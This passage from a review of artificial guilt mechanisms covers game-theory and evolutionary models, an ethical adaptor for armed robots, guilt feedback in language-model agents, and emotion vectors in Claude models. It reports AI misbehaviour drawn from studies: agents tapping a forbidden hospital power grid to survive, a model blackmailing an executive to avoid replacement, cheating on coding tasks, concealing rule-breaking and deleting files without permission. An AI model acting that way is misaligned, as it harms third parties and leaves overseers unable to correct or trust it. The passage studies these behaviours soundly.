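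- In groups of randomly paired agents playing 5,000 rounds, guilt-averse agents earned more than "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after the two players' choices match and less likely after they differ. Adding one guilt-averse agent to a small group of Pavlov agents also raised the group's earnings.
- On a grid of four squares by four, the agents had to move to catch their prey. Purely selfish learners failed to cooperate. When the agents started near the stag, guilt worked about as well as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. When they started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster, and those that updated their beliefs were fastest.
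- On a larger grid, agents could collect treasures worth 10 or attack a beast worth 300. Adding guilt and beliefs about others to an existing learning method helped two agents find the joint attack sooner, and the method also worked with four.

These are early results from small games, and the agents had a lot of help because they knew each other's payoffs and learned after every round whether the partner had followed a cooperative policy. The program calculated guilt only at the end of a round, so an agent learned to avoid disappointing its partner by first disappointing it during training and receiving a lower reward. Its anticipated guilt therefore began as guilt after the fact. This is harmless in a simulated hunt, but an armed robot would have to be trained in simulation.

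Researchers have kept the idea of a social penalty but often changed what it measures. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), "guilt" means a dislike of being better off than the other player, regardless of what that player expected. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives learning agents preferences for altruism and fairness instead of guilt.

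Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to base the size of the penalty on human data. They used an experiment in which 40 people chose between a sure payment and a gamble, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. From the participants' happiness ratings, they estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves. This gave a guilt weight of 1.118. They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, using four different weights. The penalty was the weight times the gap between the gamble's average payoff and what the partner received, so the agents did not have to guess what the partner expected.

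| Guilt weight | Share of choices that were safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People in the original experiment | 48% |

A heavier penalty clearly went with more caution. The evidence for 1.118 as the right human value is very weak, because its standard error was 7.39 and the data are compatible with no guilt at all (p = 0.44). Mehta and Shah also trained each pair from a single random starting point, so the step from 40% to 46% may be due to chance.

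### Can guilt survive among agents that feel none?

An agent that loses points when it feels guilty is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) asked when guilt-prone agents last in a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for ten rounds. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner either 2 or 4 points, while defecting changes neither score.

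An agent's guilt level starts at zero and rises by one each time it defects. When the level reaches a threshold, the agent can lower it by punishing itself, giving up γ points. The adaptor has a similar rising total and thresholds but can't lower its guilt this way. For simplicity, the researchers considered only agents that feel guilty at once and agents that never do.

They also distinguished two kinds of guilt. Non-social guilt depends only on what the agent did, while social guilt also depends on the partner, so the agent feels none if the partner defects without showing guilt. Social agents incur an extra cost, γₛ, for observing others. "Adaptive" agents start cooperating once they feel guilty.

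| Strategy | First move | Feels guilty after defecting? | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | Cooperates | Never defects | Cooperates |
| Unemotional defector | Defects | No | Defects |
| Non-social, non-adaptive | Defects | Yes | Defects |
| Non-social, adaptive | Defects | Yes | Cooperates |
| Social, non-adaptive | Defects | Unless the partner defects without guilt | Defects |
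| Social, adaptive | Defects | Unless the partner defects without guilt | Cooperates if guilty |

The researchers compared strategies in pairs by working out which was more likely to take over a large population of the other. With ten rounds, social adaptive guilt has the advantage over both non-adaptive strategies if

γ > 1 + γₛ/9

Guilt has to hurt more than cooperation costs, because otherwise it pays to keep defecting and put up with the guilt. Social adaptive guilt has the advantage over unemotional defectors if

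γ + 11γₛ < 9(b − 1)

If γ is 2, watching the partner must take away less than about 0.64 points when b is 2, or 2.27 when b is 4.

Even when both conditions are met, other agents can displace those with social guilt. Non-social adaptive agents can do so because they do not spend effort watching their partners. But they keep cooperating with partners who feel nothing, so unemotional defectors exploit them and take over. Social guilt can then spread again among the defectors. Very strong guilt can also fail, because unemotional cooperators never have to punish themselves and so displace the guilty agents. Defectors then displace the cooperators.

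How often each kind of guilt survived in the simulations depended heavily on who could meet whom.

| Population | Social guilt | Non-social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, everyone can meet everyone | Survives if γₛ is small, most often when γ is about 1 | Dies out |
| 900 agents on a grid, four neighbours each | With b = 2 and γₛ of 0 or 0.1, dominates for γ between about 1 and 8 | Survives at some settings |
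| 1,000 agents in a network with a few highly connected hubs | Can thrive even with a large γ if γₛ is low | Common when b = 4 |

On the grid with b = 4, unemotional cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs, while social guilt dominated only when γ was high. In both networks, agents copied their neighbours, so similar strategies formed clusters. A guilt-prone agent inside a cluster mostly met others that cooperated with it, which partly protected it from defectors.

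These results require repeated rounds, because with a single round the condition for beating unemotional defectors becomes γ + 2γₛ < 0, which is impossible when neither cost can be negative. The guilt-prone agents also all defect in the first round, so guilt prevents only later wrongs. The model leaves out mistakes, so every defection is deliberate, unlike the harm the adaptor deals with. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a later related paper, examines apologies and compensation among programs built on language models.

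### What carries over to an armed robot?

The basic method is easy to apply to armed robots. A robot could subtract a penalty for expected harm from the value of each attack it considers, and learn or calculate which attack is best. The definition of guilt as disappointed expectations is much less suitable.

A family that has lived under bombing for months may expect the next bomb to hit its house. Nguyen's formula would assign little guilt to a robot that bombs the house, because the family already expected it, and would give the most protection to people who felt safest. The robot could also reduce its guilt by lowering people's expectations. Warning residents to leave could save lives, but announcing that a whole district was a target would reduce the guilt for attacking it even if nobody could leave.

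A designer could avoid this by basing the robot's guilt on what people are entitled to, such as not being killed in an attack on somebody else, rather than on what they expect. The robot would no longer need to guess what civilians believe, but its guilt would become an ordinary penalty for forecast harm and retain little of guilt aversion.

The penalty would also depend on the collateral damage estimator. In the helicopter scenario, the robot predicted no casualties before its first strike, so its anticipated guilt would have been zero for any finite θ (θ × 0), and it would have dropped the bomb. Anticipated guilt can prevent a harm only if the robot foresees it, which leaves the adaptor to respond to unforeseen harm.

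The robot could do better if it allowed for its own errors. Suppose one strike in five kills two people whom the estimator missed. A robot programmed to correct for this would add 0.4 expected deaths to every forecast, even when it detected nobody near the target. Working out that correction would require reliable records of past strikes, and air forces have often failed to count the civilians they killed.

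The rewards for restraint in Cimpeanu's model are also mostly missing in war. Civilians are not players in the game, and a civilian killed by a bomb cannot return a favour in a later round. Social guilt would be a particularly bad rule for a robot, because the robot would drop its restraint if the enemy showed no remorse, and civilians who control neither side would be harmed. Non-social guilt is the better rule morally, though it is the one that unemotional defectors exploit.

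An army chooses its robots' software, so it can install a guilt penalty whether or not the penalty would spread by imitation. But commanders compare their equipment with that of others, and if a rival's robots seemed to win more often without the penalty, they would face pressure to remove it. The evolutionary models are more relevant to that danger than to how a single robot should behave.

### A cost and a removed option

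Suppose an attack is worth V to the mission, and the robot expects it to cause harm H. A robot with anticipated guilt attacks if

V > θH

For any finite θ and H, a large enough V makes the robot attack. If θ is 10 points per death and the robot expects two deaths, it turns down a target worth 15 points but attacks one worth 50. The same is true of players in Charness and Dufwenberg's game. Someone with θ = 1 who believes A trusts him completely will give up $14 to roll the die, but will keep any sum above $20.

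When the adaptor disables a weapon, the robot can no longer attack with it, whether the target is worth 50 points or 5,000. This helps if commanders tend to overrate their targets under pressure, but it also prevents justified attacks unless an operator weighs the harms and benefits and restores the weapon.

Making θ infinite would not combine the advantages of both, because the robot would refuse every attack with any expected harm. Since no forecast is certain, a robot that allowed for its own errors would expect some harm from every attack and never fire.

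A finite penalty could still be useful alongside firm prohibitions. Suppose the target is minor, but the mission requires the attack and the governor allows one forecast death. Arkin's robot would fire, but a robot with a high enough θ would hold back because the target is not worth a life. Designers would have to let the robot decline some attacks that its mission requires, which the present architecture does not allow.

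Anticipated guilt could not replace the adaptor, because it relies on the same forecast as the governor's decision. If the estimator wrongly reports that a building is empty, anticipated guilt will not restrain the robot, even just after another strike has gone wrong. A bomb that the adaptor has disabled, however, stays disabled whatever the estimator reports.

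## Do later systems that keep a guilt score behave better?

Arkin and Ulam tested the adaptor without a comparison group. Two later projects, neither involving weapons, also use a guilt variable that rises after each violation, and both report simulations with a comparison group. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave guilt to agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, defined a guilt total for machines that share a space or a task.

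### Four agents and a forbidden power grid

In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, four copies of the same language model act as agents trying to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down for good if it runs out. It can draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery until the battery is empty. It can also tap the city grid, which yields 10 units each time and never runs out. The agents are told that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that tapping it harms people, and that doing so is forbidden. Agents can also send messages, invite each other to meet, and hand over power at a discussion table.

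Each agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole run. Under scarcity, each starts with 10 units and the shared battery holds another 10, so all four can survive without using the grid if each draws 2.5 from the battery. In the other two conditions, agents start with 15 or 30 units and need no more.

The researchers tested 11 models, with ten runs for each model and condition. Under scarcity, copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, but only 45% of them survived, because they managed the battery badly and did not share power. Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash all survived and tapped the grid 36 times per run, committing a violation on 69% of the four agents' 52 combined turns. Each agent averaged nine taps, although one would have covered its whole shortfall.

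Mohammadi and Yavari then added a guilt mechanism to two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, both of which are now several generations old. They named the guilt variable "cortisol", after the stress hormone. Its value C changes each turn by the rule

C(t+1) = max(0, C(t) − 1) + 10 × V(t)

where V(t) is 1 if the agent tapped the grid on turn t and 0 if it didn't. The program also caps C at 10. When C is above a threshold, the agent's next input includes a statement that it feels strong guilt, followed by "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake." The researchers chose the rate of decay so that the effect would last about three turns, which implies a threshold of around 7.

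A single tap of the grid raises cortisol to its cap, so further taps cannot push it higher. An agent that has tapped the grid five turns in a row has the same level as one that has just tapped it for the first time. The variable therefore works as a timer that restarts with each violation, whereas the adaptor's guilt variable is a running total.

A second variable, "endorphin", represents satisfaction. It rises by 8 when an agent gives or receives power and by 5 for each turn at the discussion table. A high level adds a sentence about satisfaction and connection to the group.

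### What the guilt feedback changed

With both variables switched on, the violation rate under scarcity fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini and from 60% to 13% for Qwen. All the agents still survived.

The researchers also tested each variable separately. In a further condition, they replaced both variables with written instructions, and in another they added a memory of past violations. The table gives the average number of taps per run for all four agents combined. "Ample" means each agent started with 30 units.

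| Condition | Gemini, scarcity | Qwen, scarcity | Gemini, ample | Qwen, ample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 36.0 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 4.3 |
| Written instructions only | 8.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Guilt, satisfaction and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

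For Gemini, guilt accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Qwen also responded to satisfaction, and when resources were ample, satisfaction alone worked almost as well as guilt alone.

These effects are large, but the test was easy. An agent that starts with 10 units and taps the grid once receives 20 in total, more than it needs for the whole run. After the first violation, guilt only had to stop it from taking power it didn't need. The experiment does not show whether guilt would restrain an agent that had to choose between a second violation and shutting down.

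A simple lockout would have done better under scarcity than guilt and satisfaction together. If the grid had locked out each agent after its first tap, the four agents could have made at most four taps per run, and each would still have had enough power to survive. Like the adaptor, a lockout removes the option, so it would not have depended on how the model responded to a sentence about guilt.

### Guilt feedback or plain instructions?

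In the instructions-only condition, the agents were told at the start that they would feel guilty after tapping the grid and have an impulse to put it right. They were also told that giving or receiving power at the discussion table would bring satisfaction. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that such instructions are far less effective than feedback after the act.

Their main example supports this. Under scarcity, Qwen averaged 20.8 violations with instructions and 6.9 with guilt and satisfaction feedback, a difference far too large to be explained by variation between runs. The other comparisons do not support such a general conclusion. Gemini's results under scarcity were almost equal, at 8.5 and 8.2. When agents started with 15 units, Gemini did slightly better with feedback (6.5 against 7.3) and Qwen averaged 5.7 either way. With ample resources, instructions worked better for both models.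 Chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's difference, but it could explain Qwen's because Qwen's runs varied so much.

Timing probably explains part of this pattern. The guilt sentence appears only after a violation, so it cannot stop an agent's own first tap, whereas instructions can. If each of the four agents taps once and then stops, the total is four. The results for guilt and satisfaction with ample resources, 4.8 and 3.6, are close to that, and Qwen's result with memory under scarcity is even closer. Its average of 3.9 and standard deviation of 0.32 over ten runs mean that nine runs had four taps and one had three. The guilt feedback therefore has the same weakness as the adaptor, which cannot protect the first victims.

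Some agents never committed a violation. With memory and ample resources, Qwen averaged 0.9 taps for the whole group, so in most runs several agents never tapped the grid. Messages from guilty agents or satisfaction from meeting at the table may have deterred them.

Advance warning has a drawback too. Mohammadi and Yavari found that some agents in the instructions-only condition planned a violation and its atonement together. One Gemini agent decided to tap the grid and then relieve its guilt by giving power away at the discussion table. The researchers call this "transactional morality", and it is the usual weakness of treating guilt as a penalty.

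They add that planning to atone never arises when guilt comes only after the act. That is doubtful, because an agent that has felt the consequences of two taps could predict those of a third. They quote examples of such planning from the agents' reasoning but do not count how often it occurred. Under scarcity, planning to atone also did not lead Gemini to commit noticeably more violations than feedback did.

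Besides coming at a different time, the feedback is in the first person and appears in the agent's current situation report, while the instructions are in the second person and part of the general rules. To find out whether guilt matters, the researchers would need to test a neutral message after each tap, such as "You have just taken power from a hospital." If that worked as well as the feedback, the emotional language added nothing to a timely reminder of the harm.

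### Was the repair spontaneous?

Mohammadi and Yavari report that guilty agents discovered ways to make amends without explicit instruction. The agents apologised, called meetings and offered each other power. But the researchers had already told them, in the inserted text, that they had an impulse to rectify their mistake, so choosing how to do it was only a modest achievement.

The number of power transfers also suggests that the agents did not start sharing power spontaneously. With satisfaction feedback alone, they made at most 0.1 transfers per run. With written instructions alone, they made more transfers than with guilt and satisfaction feedback in all six combinations of model and resource level. Under scarcity, Gemini made 5.5 transfers with instructions and 2.3 with feedback. With ample resources, Qwen made 19.4 with instructions and 1.0 with feedback. The instructions also promised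 satisfaction for sharing power, so guilt may not have been the main reason for the transfers.

The researchers report that feedback increased cooperative behaviour by more than 1,000%, but most of the increase was in communication. Under scarcity, messages and invitations from Gemini's agents rose from 0.2 to 10.9 per run.

None of the repair reached the people harmed by the violations. One agent tried to make up for using the grid by giving power to the other agents, and failed only because it was in the wrong room. The simulation has no action for returning power to the hospitals, so the best an agent could do for them was to stop using the grid. This result supports Arkin and Ulam's choice to give a robot no credit for amends, since a robot could otherwise earn credit by helping its own side after harming strangers.

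### Mechanical guilt

Batzorig and colleagues are concerned with groups of machines, such as driverless vehicles, in which each member can follow its own rules and the group can still cause harm. Their "mechanical conscience" is a filter between the program that proposes an action and the motors that carry it out. Each rule i has a score φᵢ, which is negative if an action breaks the rule and zero or higher if it does not. The total violation is

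Ψ = Σᵢ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the weight of the rule. If the program proposes action u₀, the filter replaces it with the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term keeps the new action close to the proposed one, and the second penalises violations. The number η sets how strongly the filter corrects.

Suppose a vehicle's program proposes a speed of 3 where the limit is 1, and the violation is the amount by which the speed exceeds the limit. With η = 2, the filter lowers the speed to 2, which is still above the limit. It lowers the speed to 1 only if η is at least 4. A filter with a low η therefore allows part of a violation to stay closer to the original plan, whereas the prohibitions in Arkin's governor block an attack outright.

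"Mechanical guilt" is the sum of past violations:

G_T = Σ γᵗDₜ, for t from 0 to T

Dₜ is the violation Ψ at step t, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and no higher than 1. The guilt total does not appear in the formula for the filter, so two vehicles in the same situation get the same correction even if one has a perfect record and the other has broken the rules a hundred times. Batzorig and colleagues also describe a version that penalises violations expected over the next several steps, but it does not count past ones either.

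Mechanical guilt is thus a record for human overseers, as the researchers intend. It resembles a penalty-point system in which drivers never lose their licences, however many points they collect. A designer could make guilt affect behaviour by having η increase with G_T. In the speeding example, a bad record could raise η from 2 to 4, and the vehicle would then keep to the limit.

### Why the guilt total cannot fall

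Batzorig and colleagues call their long-term goal "resonant dependability", a lasting trust between people and machines. They define it by the condition that expected guilt approaches zero as time goes on:

E[G_T] → 0 as T → ∞

But each step changes the total by

G_{T+1} − G_T = γ^{T+1} D_{T+1} ≥ 0

because neither the discount nor the violation can be negative. A total that starts at zero or above and never falls can approach zero only if it is zero throughout. The condition therefore requires the expected violation to be zero at every step from the very first. A vehicle that briefly exceeds the speed limit on its first day and then drives perfectly for ten years can never meet it. The undiscounted average violation per step would be a more sensible measure, because it falls as good behaviour continues.

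The discount also makes the score less suitable for monitoring, because a fault that develops late would barely change it. If γ is 0.9, a violation of size 1 adds 1 to the total at step 0 but only about 0.005 at step 50. Even if the machine committed a violation of that size at every step from then on, its guilt would increase by at most about 0.05. Setting γ to 1 avoids this problem and turns the score into a plain total.

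### The four-agent simulation

In the main test, four simulated agents move towards random goals in a square two units wide. Their paths often cross, and they should stay at least 0.15 units apart. Batzorig and colleagues ran 200 episodes and measured the share of time steps in which agents came too close. The table gives guilt as a fraction of its level without a filter.

| Filter | Near-collision rate | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt |
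|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own rules | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Also the distance between agents | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Also a penalty for group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The complete filter prevented about 87% of near-collisions and reduced task completion by 4.9 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the distance rule. The fall in guilt is another measure of this improvement and did not cause it, because the filter does not use the guilt total.

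The result is still relevant to armed robots. Several robots could each propose an attack that is proportionate on its own, while the attacks together would destroy a neighbourhood. A governor that checked each attack separately would miss this, just as the individual filter missed most near-collisions. A rule about the combined damage could prevent it before anyone was hurt, if the forecasts were right.

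Batzorig and colleagues call Arkin's governor one of the closest predecessors of their framework, and present a cumulative guilt signal as one of their improvements on it. The adaptor, which they do not discuss, already had such a signal in 2009 and used it to restrict the robot. They describe their evaluation as illustrative and have not yet compared their filter with an ethical governor or with the leading methods for keeping learning agents safe.

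### How the guilt scores compare

| | Ethical adaptor | Mohammadi and Yavari's cortisol | Batzorig and colleagues' mechanical guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises it | Harm beyond the forecast, or human criticism | Tapping the grid | Any violation of a coded rule, in proportion to its severity |
| Do repeated violations add up? | Yes | No, one tap reaches the cap | Yes, but later ones count less if γ is below 1 |
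| Does it fade? | No, unless an operator intervenes | Yes, by 1 per turn | No |
| Effect of a high score | Switches off weapons | Adds a sentence to the agent's input | None in the filter, though people can inspect it |
| Does it remove options? | Yes | No | No |

Mohammadi and Yavari's memory condition is the best evidence in either project that guilt should not fade. Each violation left a permanent note in the agent's memory recording the turn, the cortisol level and a statement that the agent had felt guilt. Adding these notes reduced the average number of violations for both models at all three resource levels. The notes also gave the agent more text about guilt to read, so their permanence may not be the only cause of the reduction. A robot's guilt should also persist because faulty forecasting software would not correct itself within three turns.

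The simulation also detects every tap immediately and with certainty, which gives Cortisol an advantage the adaptor would lack in war. Mohammadi and Yavari acknowledge that they defined the violations in advance and that enabling agents to recognise new kinds of wrongdoing would be an important improvement. Their results therefore show what guilt feedback can do when detection is perfect.

### Emotions inside language models

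Mohammadi and Yavari express guilt in text given to the model. Other researchers have looked for emotions in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them, which gave a pattern for each emotion called an emotion vector. The "guilty" vector makes words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "blamed" more likely.

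The researchers could strengthen or weaken an emotion by adding its vector to the model's activations or subtracting it. In one test, the model plays a company's AI assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly boosted it.

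Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the model can use earlier text to keep track of a character's emotions. This is very different from the adaptor's stored total.

Their clearest results concern desperation and calm, and the evidence about guilt is thinner and less encouraging. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on a later model's abilities and risks, describes a case from training in which the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them. While it considered emptying the files instead, a pattern that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model went ahead anyway. The workaround was harmless and solved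 the task, but the case shows that a representation of guilt does not necessarily lead to restraint.

Other tests in the system card suggest that such signals can help. When the researchers strongly boosted a pattern for "unsafe and risky code", the model often stopped searching for login credentials it was not supposed to have and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate boost made misconduct more likely. Anthropic suggests that a weak signal makes the model think of the forbidden idea, while a strong one triggers a "guilt/refusal circuit". Guilt is only an interpretation here, because the three emotion vectors most similar to the pattern were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", and the similarity was weak.

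The two sets of results also seem to conflict. Calm reduced blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, strengthening "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more common. Frustration and paranoia made these actions less common, apparently because the model stopped to think more often. Perhaps calm prevents panic under threat but encourages carelessness in routine work.

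*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes another explanation, that the vectors may track the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left, and match emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering towards calm would then sometimes change the model's tone without changing what drives its behaviour. Peiris suggests testing this on episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview concealed its own rule-breaking, where Anthropic found patterns for concealment and manipulation but did not report the emotion vectors. If the vectors showed no change while those patterns were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

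Two other papers found that emotions change what models do or judge. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, altered emotions in a model's internal states and found that some of them improved safety, although strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models and asked them how acceptable various actions were. Positive emotions made the models more lenient and negative ones made them stricter, which reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. That experiment did not test how the models act.

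Giving a language model something like guilt might not restrain a weapon it controls. Engineers fixed the link between guilt and restraint in the adaptor, but a language model's link comes from training, and strengthening a signal of wrongdoing can make misconduct either less or more likely. Peiris also cites war games from 2026 in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. If the crisis itself drives that behaviour, making the model calmer or guiltier may not stop it.
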